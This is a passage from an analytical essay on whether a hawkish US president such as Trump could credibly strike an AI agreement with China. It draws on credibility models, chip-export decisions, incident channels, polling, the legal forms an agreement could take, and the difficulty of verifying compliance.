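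Trump and Xi were due to meet once more in 2026, at a summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Reactions in Washington

None of these arrangements needed a vote in Congress, so members had no easy way to block them or demand anything in return. They fought Trump over chips instead. When he approved the H200 sales in December 2025, critics included Elizabeth Warren, a liberal Democratic senator, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China. The following month, the Republican-majority House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would let Congress block such sales. It also advanced the MATCH Act, a bill on chip-making equipment that Fudan University (2026) mentions in its review of the Beijing summit.

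A hawk who makes a concession today can't count on the opposition's support as Nixon could. Nixon gave leading Democrats what they were already asking for, but Warren had not asked for chip sales and could attack Trump for being too soft.

China hawks were calmer about the talks themselves. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, Harding (2026) thought the September summit was unlikely to produce many durable agreements. He did not regard that as a failure, provided that Trump kept America's strategic leverage. Olsen (2026), in *Trump and Xi size each other up*, was content that the summit had produced no deals, because for now "delay serves America". Just as Xi arrived, a former official from Trump's administration said "There isn't a deal to be had on AI", according to a Politico report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Don’t Expect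 an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*.

Other conservatives wanted Trump to go further. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, urged him to make a treaty with Xi. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* backed guardrails and suggested in its headline that he might win the Nobel Peace Prize. Mark Beall made a similar case in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, after meeting Communist Party advisers in Beijing. When he reminded someone he met there that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons, the person replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

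Articles like these would have been harder to place in conservative outlets under a Democratic president, but this is only weak evidence for the thesis because the writers were supporting a hypothetical agreement. The hawks who stayed calm also had no grievance like the one that turned William F. Buckley and his friends against Nixon, since Trump had conceded almost nothing on AI safety and the incident channel was undefined.

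### Whether Trump counts as a hawk

Goldfien judges leaders by what they believed before they made peace. Trump began a trade war with China in 2018, restricted sales to the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019 and blamed Beijing for the Covid pandemic. Most Americans who followed the news in 2020 would have called him a China hawk.

But Trump had also been open to deals with China since his first term. On his first visit to Beijing, in 2017, he celebrated business deals worth more than $250 billion, according to the White House. In 2018 his Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese phone maker, for seven years, which nearly put it out of business. Trump lifted the ban within three months, after talking to Xi, and the Senate tried and failed to restore it. Just Security cites the case as an example of his habit of mixing tough talk with practical deals.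 In December 2024, before returning to office, he suggested that the United States and China could together "solve all of the world's problems".

His record in the months before each of his recent meetings with Xi was just as mixed:

| Meeting | Confrontation | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | Raised tariffs on China to 145% in April; ordered new nuclear tests minutes before seeing Xi | Cut the tariffs in May; let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker AI chip, the H20 |
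| Beijing, May 2026 | Kratsios accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" theft of American AI | Approved sales of the H200 |
| Washington, September 2026 | Said "Whoever wins with AI wins" | Agreed to build a "constructive relationship" and invited Xi to the White House |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Commerce Department tightened limits on chips and on renting computing power abroad | Called Xi "spectacular" and "outstanding" |

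Semafor reported the order for nuclear tests. Axios reported the accusation of theft in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), and Williams (2026) collected the compliments in *What should we have expected from the US-China summit?*

Trump's decisions on chips matter most, since they concern AI directly. Biden's rules had kept the H200 out of China. Trump allowed its sale, and still allowed it in November 2026 after tightening other restrictions. Bessent called this a "very firm line" because China could buy nothing better. Sales have been small, mainly because of China, which had approved no purchases by May and had placed few orders by November while it developed its own chips. Judged by what each president was willing to let China buy, Biden was more hawkish on AI than Trump.

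Trump's officials have defended his policy as hawkish, arguing that selling older chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But a policy that needs this much explanation won't give him a clear reputation, and voters and foreign governments judge a leader by his reputation.

In the models, a leader with an unclear reputation persuades voters less than a known hawk does. In the earlier example, voters became 87 per cent sure that peace was safe if a known hawk proposed it, and 51 per cent sure if a known dove did. If they think the leader is equally likely to be either, his proposal makes them about 60 per cent sure, so he loses three quarters of the hawk's advantage over the dove.

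Trump may also be neither a hawk nor a dove as the models define them. A hawk in these models dislikes peace and so seldom offers it. If Trump makes threats mainly to get better terms, then one would expect him to make a deal, and voters can learn little from his signature about whether the deal is safe. He would still have the political protection that Begin had, because he leads the party that would otherwise oppose him, and Republican voters have usually followed him when he changed his mind.

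The case that Trump acted against type is stronger on the danger of AI. Shortly before the September summit, he dismissed warnings that AI could destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, as reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). His agreement to a channel for AI incidents therefore gives sceptics some reason to think that such incidents are a real problem. Biden had publicly worried about AI for years, so sceptics could learn less from his agreement to talk.

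### The comparison with Nixon

Commentators disagree about whether Trump's visit to Beijing resembled Nixon's. The journalist Jonathan Alter rejects the comparison. He told the historian Julian Zelizer that the trip had "basically no diplomatic deliverables of any significance" (Alter and Zelizer, 2026, *Nixon Goes to China (1972) and Trump Goes to China (2026)*). He thinks a real "Nixon goes to China" moment for Trump would be immigration reform, because conservatives trust Trump on the issue, though Alter doesn't expect it to happen.

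Alter judges Trump by his results, but Nixon's visit also produced few immediate results. The Shanghai Communiqué left Taiwan's status unresolved, and the United States took another seven years to recognize the People's Republic. Alter's remark about immigration, however, is consistent with Cukierman and Tommasi's view that a politician's credibility depends on the issue. Trump has been far more consistent on immigration than on China.

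An opinion article in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, is more favourable. It compares Trump and Xi's contacts over AI safety to the Cold War hotlines and to Nixon's meeting with Mao, and describes a hypothetical bargain that would also cover Taiwan and a joint force against rogue AI. The hotlines are the closer comparison, because Nixon ended more than two decades of isolation, while the United States already had embassies, extensive trade and regular summits with China when Trump visited.

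After the Busan truce, Semafor contrasted Trump and Xi with Nixon and Mao, who shared an enemy in the Soviet Union. It described Trump and Xi as "long-term antagonists" making a "tactical" deal to gain time, Xi for his chip industry and Trump for a secure supply of rare earths. Advanced AI could conceivably replace the Soviet Union as a common danger. Some Chinese scholars already describe it that way, including researchers quoted by aisafetychina from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy institute. For now, both governments are more worried about each other than about AI.

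### Two presidents and a changing technology

It is hard even to decide which president achieved more. Biden got one commitment about what the two countries would do with AI, which is still the clearest that both governments have published. Trump got two arrangements for talking, as well as what Bessent heard in Shenzhen. People who think regular contact prevents accidents would prefer Trump's results, while those who doubt that talks lead anywhere would prefer Biden's.

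AI changed between the two sets of talks. In May 2024 experts in Geneva were mostly discussing what future models might do. Two years later, Chinese scholars could point to Claude Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, as an example. Xi therefore had stronger reasons to talk in 2026, whoever was president. Biden also had only nine weeks left in office when he met Xi in Lima, too little time to negotiate or run an incident channel. Trump had more than two years left when he agreed to one.

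Sarah Kreps, who helped develop the theory of the ratification premium, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Her explanation doesn't depend on either president's reputation, so it implies that a hawk and a dove would both reach roughly the same agreements as Biden and Trump did.

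The H200 sales are a better test of Trump's domestic credibility than the talks, because he let China buy chips it previously couldn't. His reputation did not reassure Moolenaar or the Republicans who voted to let Congress block the sales. He could go ahead because the law let him decide alone, as it would have let Biden.

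## Which leaders could sign an AI agreement with China

The chip sales and the incident channel needed only Trump's approval. An agreement that limited what American companies may build would probably need a new law from Congress, and voters would have to accept some risk that China would cheat. No president has tried to get such an agreement, so any view about who could get one is an inference from the models, the experiments and older cases.

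Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training and stop research they consider dangerous. A much more modest agreement could put in writing what Bessent says the two governments agreed in Shenzhen about humans and military decisions.

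### A reputation on China and a reputation on AI

Voters would want to know whether China would keep a serious agreement and whether AI is dangerous enough to be worth slowing down. A president has a separate reputation on each question. If a China hawk proposes the agreement, voters get some evidence that China would keep it, and if the president has always championed rapid AI development, they get some evidence that the danger justifies slowing down.

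| | Enthusiastic about AI | Worried about AI |
|---|---|---|
| **China hawk** | Evidence that China will comply and that AI is dangerous | Evidence that China will comply |
| **China dove** | Evidence that AI is dangerous | Little evidence of either |

JD Vance, Trump's vice-president, has spoken as both a China hawk and an AI enthusiast. In Paris in February 2025, he said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and he warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes. When he was asked that May whether the United States could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause. If a president with that record proposed limits on AI, voters could reasonably conclude that he had seen something alarming. They might also suspect that the leading AI companies had asked for the limits to keep out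 competitors.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is a China hawk who worries about AI. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to ban American companies from working with Chinese ones on AI, and in September he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced another that would make developers submit their most advanced systems for government testing. If he supported an agreement with China, voters could learn a good deal about China but would learn little about AI, because he already wanted limits on it. However, someone frightened enough of AI might sign even if he expected China to cheat a little, because he thought a partial slowdown was better than none. His signature would then be weaker evidence that China could be trusted.

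Bernie Sanders, who will be 87 in January 2029, is the clearest example of a politician who is worried about AI and conciliatory towards China. He warned against a new cold war with China in 2021 and called for a halt to new data centres in 2025. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, is harder to classify. He met Xi in Beijing in 2023, mainly to discuss climate change. He vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025.

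Few prominent politicians are both enthusiastic about AI and conciliatory towards China. Trump looked most like such a politician when he approved H200 chip sales to China. If he proposed a deal with China to limit AI, voters would have some reason to think the technology was dangerous, but they might suspect that he wanted the deal for the sake of trade.

In the earlier example, voters were 87 per cent sure that the rival would comply when a hawk proposed peace, and 51 per cent sure when a dove did. The same reasoning can cover a leader's reputation on AI as well. An agreement is sound only if China will comply and AI is dangerous enough to justify it. Suppose these two conditions are independent, an AI enthusiast is as reluctant to propose limits on AI as the hawk is to propose peace, and a leader worried about AI is as eager as the dove. The table shows how sure voters should be that a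 proposed agreement is sound, depending on how sure they were beforehand that AI is dangerous.

| President | Voters 40% sure AI is dangerous | Voters 80% sure | Proposals per 100 opportunities (at 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, enthusiastic about AI | 76% | 85% | 9 |
| Hawk, worried about AI | 45% | 75% | 20 |
| Dove, enthusiastic about AI | 45% | 50% | 30 |
| Dove, worried about AI | 26% | 44% | 65 |

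If voters doubt that AI is dangerous, only a China hawk who is enthusiastic about AI is very persuasive. If they already believe it is dangerous, a hawk who is worried about AI is nearly as persuasive as the enthusiast and proposes an agreement twice as often. Americans seem closer to believing it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent are concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. On these assumptions, a China hawk who was openly worried about AI would be the most useful president for anyone who wants an agreement.

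This effect depends on voters knowing leaders' records, and many don't. Marco Rubio's record is much clearer on China than on AI. China sanctioned him twice in 2020, when he was a senator. Voters who knew him only as a China hawk could learn little about AI from his support for limits on it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters have rarely asked directly about an AI agreement with China, and the closest question was badly loaded. In May 2026 Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult told respondents that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence", and that these rules would stop terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons and let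 America set the global standard. The question didn't mention anything the United States would have to give up. With this wording, 77 per cent supported negotiating such an agreement and 9 per cent opposed it.

In the same month, YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) asked 1,068 Americans whether US companies "should or should not share artificial intelligence research with Chinese companies". Only 10 per cent said they should, and 53 per cent said they should not. For medical research, 39 per cent supported sharing. But someone could easily oppose sharing AI research and still support an agreement on limits.

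Two other surveys asked about international AI rules without singling out China. In 2025 the University of Maryland asked Americans about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and about an international agency to enforce it. Respondents first read arguments for and against, including that enemies might use such weapons anyway. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters that asked about coordinating with allies on AI standards.

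| Survey | Proposal | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland | Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 77% | 75% |
| AI Policy Institute | Coordinating with allies on AI standards | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| ARI | Trump negotiating American rules with China | – | – | 77% |
| YouGov | Companies sharing AI research with Chinese companies | 10% | – | – |

Americans can want to beat China at AI and still want other countries involved in overseeing it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, in which 72 per cent rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. When asked whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, the largest group chose none of the options. Among the rest, multinational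 and public-private partnerships were more popular than the US government. People who were more worried about Chinese dominance were more likely to choose the US government, but they weren't significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

Distrust of Beijing is a bigger obstacle. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 per cent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, including 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats. A hawk would have to overcome more doubt among Republicans, who are also the voters most likely to listen to him.

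The American public may be changing its mind about China, as it did before Nixon's trip. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that more than half of Americans now favour cooperation and engagement, including a growing number of Republicans. But the parties still differ. In a Brookings survey from December 2026, Democrats favoured cooperation, while Republicans wanted the United States to keep its advantage (EconoTimes, *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*). In November, 60 per cent of Americans still called China unfriendly or an enemy (YouGov, *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin*, 2026).

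### Whether party, personal trust or the terms matter more

None of these surveys varied which president was making the offer, so they can't show whether a hawk would do better than a dove. They suggest that the terms matter a lot. Support ranges from 10 to 77 per cent depending on the proposal and the wording, while the hawk's advantage in the Arctic experiments was between 13 and 23 points. A dove with an attractive agreement could therefore be more popular than a hawk with a bad one. The comparison is rough, because the surveys also had different respondents, and real opponents would attack an agreement in ways that a survey question doesn't capture.

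Americans also have opinions of Trump's handling of AI that have nothing to do with whether he is a hawk. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67 per cent disapproved of it in October 2026. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that 57 per cent thought in September that he had handled AI poorly, and 23 per cent thought he had handled it well. If people think a president is careless with AI, they may not care that he is a hawk on China.

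Party loyalty affects these judgements too. Another September survey, *Trump and AI* (2026), found that 40 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats approved of Trump's AI policy. Yet similar shares of both parties, 73 per cent of Republicans and 80 per cent of Democrats, gave safety priority over innovation. Another 42 per cent of Republicans were unsure about his policy, so he could still persuade many of them, although most would probably trust him because he is their president rather than because he is a hawk.

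Neither party has a firm reputation on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters trusted Republicans slightly more in a September poll. Three weeks later, Ortutay and Sanders reported that few people thought either party had an advantage. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 22 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans said that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump did. On China, Third Way's *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* gives Republicans a lead of only 4 points, while Democrats lead by 9 on diplomacy. Voters could therefore infer little from a Republican label alone about how reluctant a president was to limit AI.

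*Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* reports experiments in which messages about the threat from China did not significantly reduce hostility between the parties. If that holds for AI, a Democratic president could not rely on a shared fear of China to win Republican votes.

### Four legal forms

The president could put an agreement into any of four legal forms, and the choice would decide how much his reputation mattered.

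| Form | Whose approval it needs | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of senators voting | New START, 2010 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | SALT I's limits on missiles, 1972 |
| Executive agreement | The president's | US–China science agreement, 1979 |
| Political statement | The president's | Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, 2024 |

Neither party has held two thirds of the Senate since 1967, so a treaty would need votes from both. An agreement approved by Congress is easier, but it still needs 60 senators while the filibuster remains. A president could make an executive agreement alone, as Carter did when he and Deng Xiaoping signed the science agreement. Biden renewed it in December 2024, but only for basic research, leaving out sensitive technologies such as AI. This suggests that a president can be cautious even when he doesn't need a vote.

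An executive agreement or a statement would be enough for promises about what the two governments themselves do, such as warning each other about accidents or keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions. To stop a private company from training a larger model, the president would also need authority from Congress. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments in a militarily significant way, and lawyers could disagree about whether AI counts. The agreements a president can make alone are therefore mostly the ones that limit AI least. A hawk's credibility would matter most for more ambitious agreements, which are more likely to need Congress.

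Congress could also demand a say in an agreement that didn't legally need its approval. In 2015 it passed a law giving itself time to review Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. The main sponsor was Bob Corker, the Republican who had helped get New START approved. He voted against the deal, which survived because 42 Democratic senators blocked a vote on rejecting it.

### Who could vouch for the agreement

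A president might need some endorsers who are trusted on China and others who are trusted on AI, because senators would have doubts about both. On China, senators would find it hard to ignore Tom Cotton of Arkansas, a hawk who became chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2025 and sees classified intelligence. He has proposed making exported AI chips report their location, which would also help to check compliance with an agreement. On AI, a possible endorser is Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who also works on defence and belonged to the small bipartisan group that led the Senate's discussions of AI in 2023. It is unclear whether either would endorse an agreement, but their support would impress colleagues who knew less about these subjects.

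AI company executives could assure senators that the danger is real. ABC News reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in development, though he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's work, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Both men know far more about advanced AI than any senator, and they appear to be speaking against their commercial interests. But senators might discount their warnings, because limits on new models could protect companies that already have the best ones.

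A president who was both a China hawk and an AI enthusiast might not need endorsements from others in either group. Hawley would mainly need someone, preferably an AI enthusiast, to confirm that AI was dangerous. Sanders would also need a China hawk's endorsement.

A dovish president would probably also have to make extra concessions to senators to win ratification (the "ratification premium"). Senators might ask for tighter controls on chip exports, which 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported in the AI Policy Institute survey, or for more weapons for Taiwan. Either could wreck the deal. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

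Another advantage for a Republican president is that Vance, Hawley and Cotton would be under pressure to support an agreement signed by a president of their own party. Some of them would probably lead the opposition if a Democrat signed the same agreement. Begin had a similar advantage in 1978.

### When the race itself looks dangerous

A belief that the AI race is dangerous makes continued conflict harder to bear. In Schultz's model, that favours a first move by a moderate hawk. But the same belief also makes winning less attractive, which could change who moves first.

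In the earlier example, mutual cooperation is worth 10 points to a moderate leader, exploiting the other side 6, mutual conflict 2 and being exploited 0. Based only on the immediate payoffs, he should cooperate if he thinks there is at least a 33 per cent chance that the rival will too. If an out-of-control AI could harm everyone, whoever built it, so that any racing costs both countries 3 points, the moderate needs to be only 22 per cent sure. Even a hard-liner, who would previously have exploited any cooperating rival, now gets 9 points from racing alone and 10 from mutual cooperation, so he should cooperate if he is at least 89 per cent sure that the rival will too.

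With trust at 30 per cent, as in the earlier example, the added danger would be enough to make a moderate cooperate. This includes moderate doves, although they might still hold back to avoid looking soft. If the danger were great enough and both governments believed in it, the kind of president in office would matter much less.

Fear has the opposite effect if people think the great danger is that China will build the most powerful AI first. Being exploited is then much worse than 0, say −6, while the other payoffs stay the same. The moderate now needs to be 67 per cent sure that China will comply before he cooperates. Warnings that AI is dangerous could therefore make an agreement more or less likely, depending on which of the two fears they spread.

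Many Americans fear both AI and falling behind China. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports a September poll in which 63 per cent of respondents thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. An April survey, reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), was more encouraging for supporters of limits. Most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. That question was about American rules, though, which China could have ignored, whereas an agreement would bind China at least on paper.

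A 2018 experiment suggests that leaders could shift these opinions only slightly. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested how Americans responded to different messages about an AI arms race with China. Most had little effect. The exception was a message about the risk of war, which reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. Few people had used an advanced AI system at the time, so the results may be a poor guide to opinion now.

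### What Xi seems to want

Xi wants AI to make China richer and stronger, and to keep control of it. In October 2023 he announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leaders, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He asked for both early-warning systems and Chinese self-reliance in AI chips and software. In September 2026, beside Trump in Washington, he said the two countries had the "responsibility to develop and manage AI for good", ABC News reported.

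Xi Jinping has been calling for human control of AI since Biden was president, so his statements are poor evidence that he was waiting for a hawk. They also commit him to very little, because the Communist Party already censors Chinese chatbots and supervises the companies that make them. Americans would learn much more if he let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. China has been unwilling to accept similar inspections of its nuclear weapons, and in 2020 it refused to join Washington and Moscow in talks to limit them.

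Xi has an obvious reason to want a limit on AI development while American companies are ahead, as long as it doesn't keep China behind permanently. He might want limits on new models together with access to better chips, and American hawks would object to both. They would also suspect him of trying to slow American companies down so that China could catch up. The American public might be less suspicious. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 per cent thought the United States was. An offer from Xi to stop would be more convincing if China were ahead, because he would be giving up a lead.

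Goldfien's theory implies that an American president should worry less about whether Xi can get an agreement accepted at home than about whether he means it. Xi faces no election and abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior military officers, including one of its two top generals, so the army doesn't seem able to constrain him much either. He could still have trouble making officials and companies comply. For example, a provincial government that had paid for a large data centre would have good reason to hide what it was doing there.

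Few Americans would call Xi a dove, so on Goldfien's account he is not a promising partner. A serious AI accident in China might give him as urgent a reason to cooperate as the Soviet army gave Mao. Without one, he may prefer to sign statements that commit him to little, whoever is the US president.

### If nobody can check

Missile treaties rely on satellites and inspectors to count silos. AI is harder to monitor. Large data centres are visible and the most advanced chips come from a few factories, but an inspector can't tell from outside what a chip is computing, and an engineer can carry a better training method in her head. Scher and colleagues propose tracking the chips and checking how their owners use them, because the two countries don't trust each other. The methods are still immature.

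Voters who can't rely on inspectors have to rely on the president, but this helps a hawk only if he knows more than they do about whether the rival will comply. In the original example, he always knows. Suppose instead that his intelligence agencies are right only 70 per cent of the time, and that he otherwise behaves as before. Voters should then be 57 per cent sure that the agreement is safe if a hawk proposes it, compared with 44 per cent if a dove does. The gap falls from 36 points to about 12. Voters would still have reason to prefer the hawk's judgement, but only slightly, and a sensible hawk with information this poor might not propose an agreement at all.

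Inspections would also have to cover private companies. In a May survey by American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, 70 per cent of Americans (76 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats) thought the Communist Party controlled both China's private companies and its military, so that helping one could help the other. If those respondents are right, an agreement that applied only to military AI would be nearly worthless. American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors near their newest models.

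### After January 2029

Trump's successor takes office on 20 January 2029. Because Trump can't run again, he has no need to reject a good agreement to keep China as a campaign issue, as the hawk in Melnick and Smith's model sometimes does. Vance or another Republican candidate might still want him to reject one. In the model's main example, the rival stops making offers to a hawk about five months before an election. The payoffs in that example are invented, but if Xi followed the same schedule, he would have until about June 2028 to make Trump an offer.

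In Schultz's model, a Democrat who succeeded Trump would probably keep an agreement that Trump had made. A more hawkish Republican might drop it, as Bush dropped a treaty of Nixon's and Trump dropped one of Reagan's. If a Democrat signs an agreement after 2029, any later Republican president might drop it. Writing its limits into American law would give it some protection, because a president acting alone can abandon a statement but cannot repeal a law without Congress. A president could still announce that the United States no longer considered itself bound to China, or enforce the law badly.

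Advances in AI may undermine an agreement sooner than any president does. If the agreement limited the computing power used in training, negotiators would have to guess how much a dangerous system needed. If researchers then found a way to build one with a tenth as much, both countries could comply and still end up with the systems they had meant to prevent. A later president would have to renegotiate the limit and persuade voters and senators again.
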